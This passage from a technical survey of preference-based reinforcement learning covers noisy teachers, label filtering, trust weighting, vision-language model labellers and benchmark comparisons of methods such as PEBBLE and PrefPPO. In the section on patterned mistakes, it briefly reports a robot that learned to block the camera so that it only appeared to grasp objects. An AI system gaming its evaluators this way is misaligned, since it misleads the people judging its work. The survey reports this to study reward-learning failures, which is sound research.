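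$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}},$$

where $R$ is the true total reward and $\beta$ is called the rationality coefficient. A $\beta$ of zero gives coin flips, and a very large $\beta$ gives an error-free teacher. On Walker, where a step earns at most one point, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks the worse segment 27% of the time if the totals differ by one point, but only 0.7% of the time if they differ by five. Its errors therefore fall mostly on close pairs, whereas the mistake-making teacher is just as likely to get an obvious pair wrong.

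Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO with these teachers on two locomotion and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods often did badly with the two teachers that give wrong answers, the random one and the one that makes mistakes. PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most cases, especially on the robot-arm tasks.

On the walking quadruped, the teachers that skipped queries or called ties produced better results than the error-free teacher, probably because the error-free teacher has to pick a winner even when two segments are almost equal. If the segments earn 20.1 and 20.0, it gives the same label as it would for a pair that earns 40 and 5, and training pushes the scores apart in both cases. A tie instead pulls the two scores together, which is nearly right for the close pair. Skipping removes comparisons between two failures, whose order may have little to do with walking.

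### Why one wrong answer costs so much

Suppose the reward model correctly gives the better segment a 95% chance of being the teacher's choice. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$ if the teacher chooses that segment and $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$ if the teacher presses the wrong key. The correct answer increases the gap between the two segments' scores with a gradient of size 0.05, while the wrong answer decreases it with a gradient of size 0.95. It therefore takes 19 correct answers about similar pairs to balance one mistake.

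Wrong labels do limited harm when there is plenty of data. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the loss is lowest when the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.9, so the model underestimates large differences but still ranks the segments correctly. With only 100 queries, there may be no similar pair with a correct answer to offset a wrong one. A flexible network can then fit the wrong answer by changing the reward for the states in that pair, and the policy will be trained on the altered reward.

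Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the damage with label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. On Walker, with 500 queries and the mistake-making teacher, it helped only marginally, possibly because smoothing does little to reduce the slope from a wrong answer. In the example above, the slope falls only from 0.95 to 0.90.

They presented this as following Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 method allows for random answers by changing the predicted probability instead of the label. That reduces the slope in the example to 0.45. If the model is 99.9% confident, the slope falls to 0.02, compared with 0.95 under smoothing. Answers that contradict a very confident model therefore have little effect under the 2017 method. This is useful when the teacher is wrong, but it slows learning when the model is wrong.

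### How crowds differ from scripted teachers

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared an error-free scripted teacher with a crowd. They trained Walker to stand, walk and run, using 1,000 labelled pairs per task in ten rounds. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. In total, 2,033 people made about 280,000 individual judgements.

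The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000 with the reward model fixed. The table gives normalised returns before and after step 190,000, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Crowd, before | Scripted, before | Crowd, after | Scripted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

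The two kinds of teacher gave almost the same results until the questions stopped. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can't guide the robot as precisely once its behaviour is close to the target and the clips look alike. But agreement between people rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another possibility is that people agreed on something other than the task's reward. Standing had the largest gap in performance and the lowest agreement between the crowd's answers and the scripted ones. In the published frames, the Walker that the crowd taught to walk is running, with both feet off the ground. The scores also favour the scripted teacher because they measure the same reward it uses to answer.

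In the first round, the crowd and the scripted teacher judged the same pairs, so their labels can be compared directly. After another 20,000 training steps, the crowd's labels had produced the better policy on all three tasks, with scores of 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. Yet the crowd's labels matched the scripted ones on only 71%, 75% and 58% of pairs.

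Some of the mismatches arose because the crowd often chose ties and the scripted teacher never did. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties explain the crowd's early lead, which fits B-Pref's results on the quadruped. A low match with a scripted teacher therefore does not by itself show that human labels are poor.

### Estimating how consistent a teacher is

The usual Bradley–Terry formula sets the rationality coefficient $\beta$ to 1 for everyone. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) instead estimated $\beta$ by asking people to answer according to a reward the researchers already knew and finding the value that best explained the answers. They then used that value to learn an unknown reward.

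Overestimating $\beta$ did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true scores of two options differ by 1 and the person picks the worse one. With an assumed $\beta$ of 1, the true reward gives that answer a probability of 27%, so the mistake is only weak evidence against that reward. With an assumed $\beta$ of 5, the probability is 0.7%, so a single mistake almost rules it out. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low guess for $\beta$ when no good estimate is available.

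Most of the evidence comes from simulated grid worlds with rewards based on a few features. In a study with seven people, estimating $\beta$ helped when they gave demonstrations through a difficult interface, but made little difference when they answered comparisons, which they did almost perfectly.

The estimate may matter even less for a neural reward model with a single teacher, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward gives the same predictions. A network that can rescale its rewards can therefore compensate for a wrong $\beta$. Rescaling doesn't work when several teachers of different reliability share one reward model, because no single scale suits them all.

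### Filtering out suspect answers

A label may be wrong if the reward model gives it a very low probability. *RIME* filters labels on this basis, using the KL divergence of the model's predicted preference from the teacher's label, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the teacher makes a definite choice, this divergence equals the cross-entropy loss. *RIME* derives a lower bound on the divergence for wrong labels, which justifies removing labels above a threshold. A threshold of 2.3, for example, would remove labels to which the model gives less than a 10% chance.

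A label may have a high loss because the reward model is wrong. If the model overrates Hopper's dive, for example, the teacher's first rejections of the dive will have a high loss, and a strict filter will discard them even though they could correct the reward. *RIME* designed its filter to allow for unstable training and the robot's changing behaviour, which ordinary methods for noisy labels don't have to handle.

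A program can also reverse the most suspect labels instead of removing them. This fixes the label if the teacher made a mistake, but turns a useful correction into a false label if the teacher was right.

Keeping only the answers that people agree on can make the trained policies worse. When Metcalf and colleagues trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the policies scored 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. Running was slightly better, at 1.08 against 1.01. Filtering for high agreement may keep mostly obvious comparisons and leave out the close ones and the ties.

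### Learning whom to trust

If the program knows who gave each answer, it can judge the teachers as well as the answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each teacher $k$, together with a shared reward model:

$$\hat P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k\,(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Suppose the first segment's score is 2 points higher than the second's. A teacher with a trust value of 1 should choose the first segment 88% of the time, a teacher with a value of 0 half the time, and a teacher with a value of −1 12% of the time. When the teacher with a value of −1 chooses the second segment, the program treats the choice as evidence for the first. A teacher who misread the instructions and answers every question backwards can therefore be as informative as a reliable one.

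Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the formula's predictions unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from the answers whether the program has learned the right reward or its opposite. To address this, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in all teachers and every reward at zero, so that the first updates follow the majority.

In 200 simulated runs with three reliable teachers and one who answered backwards, this method always found the right reward. Starting from large random rewards found it only 36% of the time. With one reliable teacher and three backward ones, the method learned the opposite reward every time.

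They then added the trust values to PEBBLE, again with three reliable teachers and one backward one, each of whom labelled different pairs. On the task of sweeping an object into a hole, the trust method succeeded about 85% of the time. *RIME* reached roughly half that, plain PEBBLE stayed near zero, and SAC with the true reward reached 100%. On the running cheetah, the trust method earned about 800 points and the best alternative, again *RIME*, at most 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random, which is closer to what *RIME* was designed for, since it detects individual bad answers without tracking who gave them.

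A teacher who always answers backwards can be more useful than one who answers at random. On Walker, with 500 comparisons from five teachers, two of them reliable and two random, the score was 533 when the fifth answered backwards and 263 when the fifth also answered at random. But people who reverse every answer are presumably rare. In the simulations, a teacher who reversed only some answers got a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so the program mostly ignored that teacher instead of correcting the answers.

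Using trust values also means assuming that everyone wants the same thing. If three people want a fast cheetah and a fourth wants a slow, energy-saving gait, the fourth person's answers will look reversed. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could then override a legitimate minority preference.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

B-Pref's mistake-making teacher gives wrong answers 10% of the time regardless of what the clips show, but real errors often depend on what is in the clip. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines several kinds of noise that depend on features of the behaviour and uses them to test existing algorithms on locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Methods designed to remove noisy labels had difficulty detecting these errors.

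OpenAI trained a robot that blocked the camera's view and only appeared to grasp objects. If every labeler makes the same mistake whenever the view is blocked, the wrong answers are consistent, and the reward model learns to predict them. Their loss is then low, so a filter that removes surprising answers will keep them. Asking more people won't help either if they all see the same misleading picture, and OpenAI's researchers had to change the picture.

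### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can answer preference queries in place of human labellers. Yufei Wang and coauthors introduced this approach, called RL-VLM-F, in 2024. For each pair of images, RL-VLM-F prompts the model first to analyse how well each image fits a written description of the task, and then to give a preference. It trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on these preferences.

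Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked the model GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images in a single call. They trained the reward with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The first image has to win against all the others, the second against all that remain, and so on:

$$\hat P[o^1 \succ o^2 \succ \cdots \succ o^K] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat r(o^k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(o^j)}}$$

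If three images have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$.

The next table gives success rates on three Meta-World tasks after 100,000 steps, averaged over five runs. The last row is a baseline with access to the real reward. All methods chose their images at random.

| Labels | Calls per run | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
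|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F, pairs | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| One call per pair | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of three | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Real reward | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The vision-language model's labels were good enough to train the robot to open a drawer, but on the other two tasks the robot succeeded at most about half as often as with the real reward. Rankings had no consistent advantage over pairs, and with standard errors of up to 21 points, most differences between the labelling methods could be due to chance. A ranking of five images contains ten comparisons, but they aren't independent, because misjudging one image can make up to four of them wrong.

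At three to five seconds per answer, a person could judge 728 pairs in 36 to 61 minutes. Machine labels therefore save at most about an hour per run, though the saving becomes substantial over many runs and tasks. Katkuri and colleagues also tried a single ranking of three images per round, which needed only 182 calls. With this method, success at opening the drawer fell to 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

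These figures don't include the work of making the images easy to judge. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera positions and tasks, and they made the robot transparent so it wouldn't hide the object. They also found that the models struggled with grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successes on a reaching task.

Katkuri and colleagues judged the labels by the resulting policies, so it is hard to say how often the labels were wrong. The closest figures come from MAPL's tests, where language models received the robot's state as numbers and their labels agreed with an expert's reward 68% to 98% of the time.

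The pattern of the errors may matter more than their number. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* finds that errors in labels from vision-language models resemble noise that depends on features. A model that misreads a certain camera angle will probably misread it every time, so asking it again won't average the error away. Because the model sees only still images, labeling this way also suits tasks such as closing a door better than ones such as a backflip.

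### Getting more comparisons from people

A better interface can also reduce the work of labeling. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lets people compare groups of clips. The program sorts similar clips into a tree and displays it as a circular chart. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong and chooses the better group.

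The program pairs clips from a group of $m$ with clips from a group of $n$, creating $\max(m, n)$ pairs so that each clip appears at least once. Kompatscher and colleagues first tried using all $m \times n$ pairs, but the resulting policies often stopped improving while their behaviour was still mediocre.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes teaching Hopper with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of them were wrong according to the task's reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Both error rates are close to the 10% used in B-Pref. The average return was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but ten people were too few to establish the difference. Participants found the group interface more efficient but more mentally demanding.

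In a separate demonstration, Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences that took 34 minutes to collect.

A simulated user reached returns 69% higher with the group interface than with pairs. However, this user chose which groups to compare by looking up their true returns, which a person can only estimate. When the program chose the groups and both methods had the same number of preferences, groups did worse than pairs. Groups therefore seem to help mainly by producing more labels, unless the user is good at finding informative comparisons.

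In *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), people watch the learner and continuously rate its behaviour, and the program turns these ratings into comparisons, so no separate queries are needed. Raw ratings are unreliable because people's standards change. Someone may reward exploration at first and later expect the learner to reach the goal. The program therefore compares only clips rated within the same five seconds. Ten ratings in that time give 45 pairs, and the program records a tie if two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale.

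Ji and Chen used ratings from 50 people on three image-based, game-like tasks. With ratings from only the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, learning from comparisons worked better than learning to predict the ratings directly. Learning from comparisons did slightly worse on a treasure-hunting task when the ratings came from all 50 people.

Ji and Chen then trained a reward model for each person and took a vote of the 50 models on every pair, using the share of votes as the label. This gave the best results with both groups of people, and on the two harder tasks it beat a reward designed by experts. Simply pooling everyone's comparisons worked better on the easiest task but worse on the other two, so on those two the gain came from voting as well as from extra data. However, the method needed ten minutes from each of 50 people, which is more than eight hours of human attention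 for one task.

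## How the families compare on labels, steps and final performance

Nobody seems to have compared all four families on the same tasks, with the same teacher and budgets. Two studies from 2021 compare on-policy and off-policy learning directly, but most of the evidence on the other families comes from separate experiments that are hard to combine.

### PEBBLE against Preference PPO

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE against Preference PPO (PrefPPO), their on-policy version of the 2017 method, on the running cheetah, Walker and the walking quadruped. An error-free scripted teacher answered 400, 700 or 1,400 queries for PEBBLE and 1,400 or 2,100 for PrefPPO, with ten runs each. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic (SAC) trained on the true reward, while PrefPPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100. On six robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE, given between 2,500 and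 50,000 queries, again matched SAC and did better than PrefPPO.

The 2017 contractors needed three to five seconds per query. At that rate, a person could answer 1,400 queries for the locomotion tasks in 70 to 117 minutes, or 2,100 in 105 to 175 minutes. The largest robot-arm budget, 50,000 answers for the hardest tasks, would take 42 to 69 hours, which is more than a working week.

In PEBBLE's training settings, the teacher answered 140 queries every 20,000 environment steps on Walker and the cheetah, so 1,400 queries take about 200,000 steps. Sessions on the quadruped were half as large, so the same number takes about 400,000. The 50,000 robot-arm queries, asked in sessions of 128 every 4,800 steps, take about 1.9 million. The policy may need more steps after the last query to reach its final performance. Lee and colleagues also marked the level at which PPO and PrefPPO settled, so PrefPPO's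 shortfall isn't due to stopping its training too early.

PEBBLE and PrefPPO differed in more than how they used old data. PEBBLE explored before its first query, and part of its lead came from this exploration, since it also helps PrefPPO. PEBBLE also chose queries by entropy, while PrefPPO chose them by ensemble disagreement.

B-Pref removed both of these differences. PEBBLE, PrefPPO and the two true-reward baselines all explored first, with PEBBLE exploring for 10,000 steps and PrefPPO for 32,000. Both preference methods chose queries by disagreement. PEBBLE still did better in most cases, especially on the robot arm. This is better evidence for SAC with relabelling, although the two policy networks also differed in size.

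Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each task. For PrefPPO on the robot arm, they chose among 20 combinations of four intervals between feedback sessions and five session sizes. Trying each combination once with 10,000 queries would use 200,000 answers. A program can generate these automatically, but a person would need at least 167 hours. The query budgets in these studies exclude the answers used for tuning, so they understate how many a new task would require.

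### Steps, computation and a counterexample

Metcalf and colleagues gave PPO and SAC the same step limits, 500,000 on Walker and the cheetah and a million on the quadruped. PrefPPO did so poorly with numerical states that they left it out of their experiments with camera images. Equal step limits are a fair test of sample efficiency, but they are weak evidence of how well an on-policy method such as PPO would perform with more training. Merk and colleagues trained PrefPPO on Walker for 4 million steps.

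Counting environment steps also ignores computation. With one training step per environment step and the batches of 1,024 transitions that PEBBLE used for locomotion, SAC trains on each transition about a thousand times on average, while PPO trains on each only a few times. SAC's heavy reuse of data is worthwhile on a physical robot, but not when a graphics card runs thousands of simulations.

On-policy learning doesn't always need more labels. On its narrow walking tasks, DAPPER, which uses PPO, needed about a tenth as many queries as PEBBLE. This suggests that the number of labels needed depends more on what the teacher sees and how much the reward model has to learn than on whether the learner keeps its old data.

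### Three reasons for a low final score

A robot trained from preferences can end up with a low score because its reinforcement learning algorithm is weak, because its reward model is wrong, or because training stopped too soon. Let $J_{\max}$ be the best achievable return, $J_{\text{true}}$ the level at which the learner settles on the true reward, $J_{\text{pref}}$ the level at which it settles on the learned reward, and $J_{\text{end}}$ its score when training stops. Then

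$$J_{\max}-J_{\text{end}} = \underbrace{(J_{\max}-J_{\text{true}})}_{\text{learner's ceiling}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{pref}})}_{\text{reward errors}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{pref}}-J_{\text{end}})}_{\text{stopping early}}.$$

The middle term can be negative, because a learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from than the true one.

Normalised return compares $J_{\text{end}}$ only with the same learner's score on the true reward, so a weak learner can score well. Suppose one learner settles at 600 points on the true reward and 570 on preferences, and another settles at 900 and 810. Their ratios are 0.95 and 0.90, but the second learner scores 240 points more when trained on preferences. If both runs stop early, the ratio also hides some of the return lost by stopping. A learner that has reached 270 points from preferences and 300 from the true reward has a ratio of 0.90,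 even if both runs would have reached 900 with more training.

On Walker, PPO with the true reward averaged 931 points in Merk and colleagues' experiments, and SAC averaged 949 in Hu and colleagues'. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in other ways, but PPO can evidently score almost as high as SAC on this task. PrefPPO's best score averaged only 719, so nearly all of its shortfall must come from errors in the learned reward or from stopping early.

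B-Pref gives some evidence on the other tasks, where PEBBLE led in most cases. Early stopping can't explain that lead, because the scores describe performance at convergence. A higher ceiling for SAC can't explain it either if Lee and colleagues normalised each method's score by dividing it by its own learner's baseline, as their definition implies. The most likely cause is then reward errors. PrefPPO may get a worse reward model from the same number of answers because its slower progress gives the teacher poorer clips to compare. The argument is weaker for the robot arm, where Lee and colleagues used success rates.

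To tell whether a low score comes from reward errors or from stopping training too early, a researcher can hold the learned reward constant and continue training. If the score keeps rising, the policy needed more steps. If it levels off below the true-reward baseline, the reward is the more likely problem, and more preference labels may help. For example, QPA's progress on the quadruped stalled after the last query, which points to the reward.

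Some studies average the ratio over all of training, so it also reflects how fast a method learns. In Metcalf and colleagues' tests on Walker, PEBBLE's average ratio was 0.59 with 250 queries, 0.74 with 500 and 0.85 with 1,000. The last figure is consistent with the finding that PEBBLE matches SAC with 1,400, because the average includes the slow start. On the quadruped, their own method, REED, averaged 1.3 with 2,000 queries. REED must have been ahead mainly because it learned faster. If SAC finishes at about 925, as it did for Hu and colleagues, a final ratio of 1.3 would require about 1,200 points on a task with a maximum of 1,000.

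### PEBBLE's successors under one protocol

Metcalf and colleagues compared REED with SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, using the settings from each method's original paper. The table shows each method's average score across three locomotion tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with two budgets per task.

| Method | Locomotion | Robot arm | All ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
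| RUNE | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| SURF | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| REED, distillation | 0.80 | collapsed | 0.47 |
| REED, contrastive | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

RUNE, which encourages exploration where the reward is uncertain, did no better than PEBBLE overall in this comparison and did worse on the robot-arm tasks. In the original RUNE experiments, it matched or beat PEBBLE on every robot-arm task. The two studies share one task, sweeping an object into a hole. With 10,000 queries, RUNE led PEBBLE on that task by 20 percentage points in the original experiments, but by only 0.01 on the normalised scale in this comparison. The original experiments reported the best of three settings for RUNE, which may explain part of the difference.

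The distillation version of REED has the best average on locomotion but one of the worst overall, because its collapsed runs count as zero in the overall average. A single average can therefore make a method look mediocre when it does very well on one type of task and fails on another.

*PB²* (2025) compares PEBBLE, RUNE, QPA and RIME with a new method that trains three policies at once. One policy maximises the learned reward alone. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states where a classifier can identify which policy is acting, as long as their predicted return stays close enough to the first policy's. The teacher then compares segments from different policies, which should be easier to tell apart than two segments of nearly identical behaviour.

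With an error-free teacher, PB² and QPA performed about equally well on the locomotion tasks. With a teacher that answered at random whenever two segments' returns were within 10% of each other, PB² averaged about 750 points on Walker over ten runs, compared with about 400 for QPA and about 350 for PEBBLE.

This teacher becomes less useful as the robot improves. Once Walker earns between 46 and 50 points in every 50-step clip, all the differences are below 10% and every answer is random. A method that shows the teacher different behaviours has a clear advantage here. The experiment is good evidence that varied clips help when people guess between clips of similar quality, but it doesn't show that PB² learns more from careful answers.

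With very small budgets, the ranking changed from one budget to the next. The table shows average returns over five runs on a task where a point moves across a plane, and higher returns are better.

| Queries | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
| 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |

QPA ranked last with four queries and first with ten. PB² did worse with eight queries than with six. More information shouldn't hurt performance, so results must vary a lot between runs. In a maze, PB² ranked last with eight queries and first with 20.

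Other recent comparisons cover only some of the methods. Ni and colleagues added their method, SENIOR, to both PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net and compared the two versions with five existing methods on six robot-arm tasks. Using two base methods makes it easier to see SENIOR's contribution. Hosseini and colleagues compared their own trust-based method with PEBBLE and RIME when some teachers answered backwards or at random.

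The people who ran each of these comparisons had also invented one of the methods. They knew their own method best and chose the tasks and the teacher, which could favor their method but doesn't make the results wrong. RUNE's results suggest how much a method's advantage can shrink when someone else runs the experiment.

### Online against offline learning

No published experiment appears to compare the final policies of online and offline methods trained on the same task with the same number of preference labels. Yang and colleagues, who developed the offline method FB-PbRL, describe interactive methods as another line of work, and researchers in the two areas mostly use different tasks and scales.

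An offline method takes no environment steps during learning, but somebody has to make the recordings it learns from, so a fair comparison depends on how those recordings are counted. The ones that Taranovic and colleagues used for PAWS included some from SAC policies that were already nearly perfect, whereas an online method would start with a robot that can't do the task. It would be reasonable to include all the steps used to train those SAC policies in the offline method's total only if someone made the recordings for this purpose, rather than reusing ones a laboratory already had.

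*PrefO2O*, by Wang and colleagues, comes closest to spanning offline and online learning, because it learns from recorded comparisons on old tasks and then practises a new one. They compared it with SAC trained on the true reward and with a similar learner that received scripted labels for the new task. All three methods practise online, so the experiment measures the value of transferred preferences rather than the difference between online and offline learning.

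Comparisons among offline methods are more common. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), which has no separate reward network, did badly in the PAWS experiments. It also consistently lagged behind other methods in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which tested eight robot-arm tasks with 100 and 200 labels. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee better results when labels are few.

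### Why scores from different papers don't combine

Numbers from different papers can't reliably fill the gaps, because the studies used different training settings. PEBBLE's success rate at opening a drawer, for instance, seems to rise smoothly with the number of queries, but the rise mixes the effect of extra answers with the effects of those settings. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from 1,250 queries in Hejna and Sadigh's tests, succeeded 58% of the time with 3,000 in Hu and colleagues' tests, and reached 94% with 5,000 and 98% with 10,000 in Liang and colleagues' tests. The original experiments used 25,000 or 50,000 queries for the same task.

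Query budgets also vary for other tasks. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with PEBBLE on door opening with 1,000 queries, while Hu and colleagues used 3,000 and Liang and colleagues up to 4,000. A method designed for small budgets can beat PEBBLE at 1,000 queries but lose its advantage at 4,000.

The amount of information in a query also varies between studies. For the robot arm, PEBBLE's original experiments used 10-step segments and B-Pref used 25-step segments. One answer therefore covers 20 state-action pairs in PEBBLE and 50 in B-Pref.

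Scripted teachers with the same name can behave differently:

- **Ties.** The limit for calling a tie is 10% of the current policy's average in B-Pref and 0.5% in Metcalf and colleagues' tests. The PB² teacher is supposed to follow B-Pref's, but it picks a winner at random, which pushes two nearly equal scores apart instead of together.
- **Skipped queries.** B-Pref's skipping teacher discards only pairs of poor segments, while Metcalf and colleagues' version discards 10% of pairs at random, including useful ones.

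Researchers also summarise their runs differently. B-Pref reports the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. If four runs out of five succeed every time and one always fails, the ordinary mean is 80% and the interquartile mean is 100%. The PAWS experiments report the highest score during training instead of the final one. Offline studies such as *LEASE* scale scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, so a score of 80 in those studies isn't equivalent to a normalised return of 0.8.

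Finally, a baseline may be tested under conditions it wasn't designed for. Wang and colleagues point out that Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method had thousands of labels for each of about ten earlier tasks in its original paper. In the PrefO2O experiments on Meta-World, it had 100 labels for each of three earlier tasks and did poorly. That result is useful to anyone with only 300 labels, but it isn't evidence against the method for a laboratory with a large collection of earlier tasks.

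### The four families side by side

In the table, M marks a measured result and I marks an inference from how the methods work or from separate studies. The figures come from different tasks, so they show typical scale but can't be used to rank the families.

| | On-policy | Off-policy with relabelling | Offline reward learning | No separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | 700 nearly matched the true reward in 2017; 2,100 fell short on three later tasks (M) | 1,400 matched the true reward on three locomotion tasks; robot-arm budgets reached 50,000 (M) | 10 to 2,000 in most tests (M) | 50 or 500 for PAWS; 10,000 in CPL's main tests (M) |
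| **New environment steps** | 4 million for Walker, 30 million for drone loops (M) | Usually 500,000 to 1 million for locomotion (M) | None, apart from making the recordings | None, apart from making the recordings |
| **Computation** | Low per step, and easy to run in parallel (I) | High per step, because the learner reuses old data many times (I) | No simulator needed, but reward and critic both need training (I) | Lower for CPL: 10.2 hours against 16.5 for P-IQL with images (M) |
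| **Ceiling** | Close to SAC's on Walker, given enough steps (I) | Level with SAC on the true reward, given enough labels (M) | Depends on what the recordings cover (M) | Depends on the recordings, with no practice to go beyond them (I) |
| **Main failure** | Slow progress gives the teacher poor clips to compare (I) | Reward errors persist after the last query (I) | Nobody sees a reward error until the policy runs (I) | With few labels, some methods do worse than copying the recordings (M) |
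| **Suitable use** | Fast parallel simulators (I) | Slow simulators or physical robots, where steps are expensive (I) | Varied recordings of a robot that is costly or dangerous to train (I) | Good recordings of behaviour that needs only refinement (I) |
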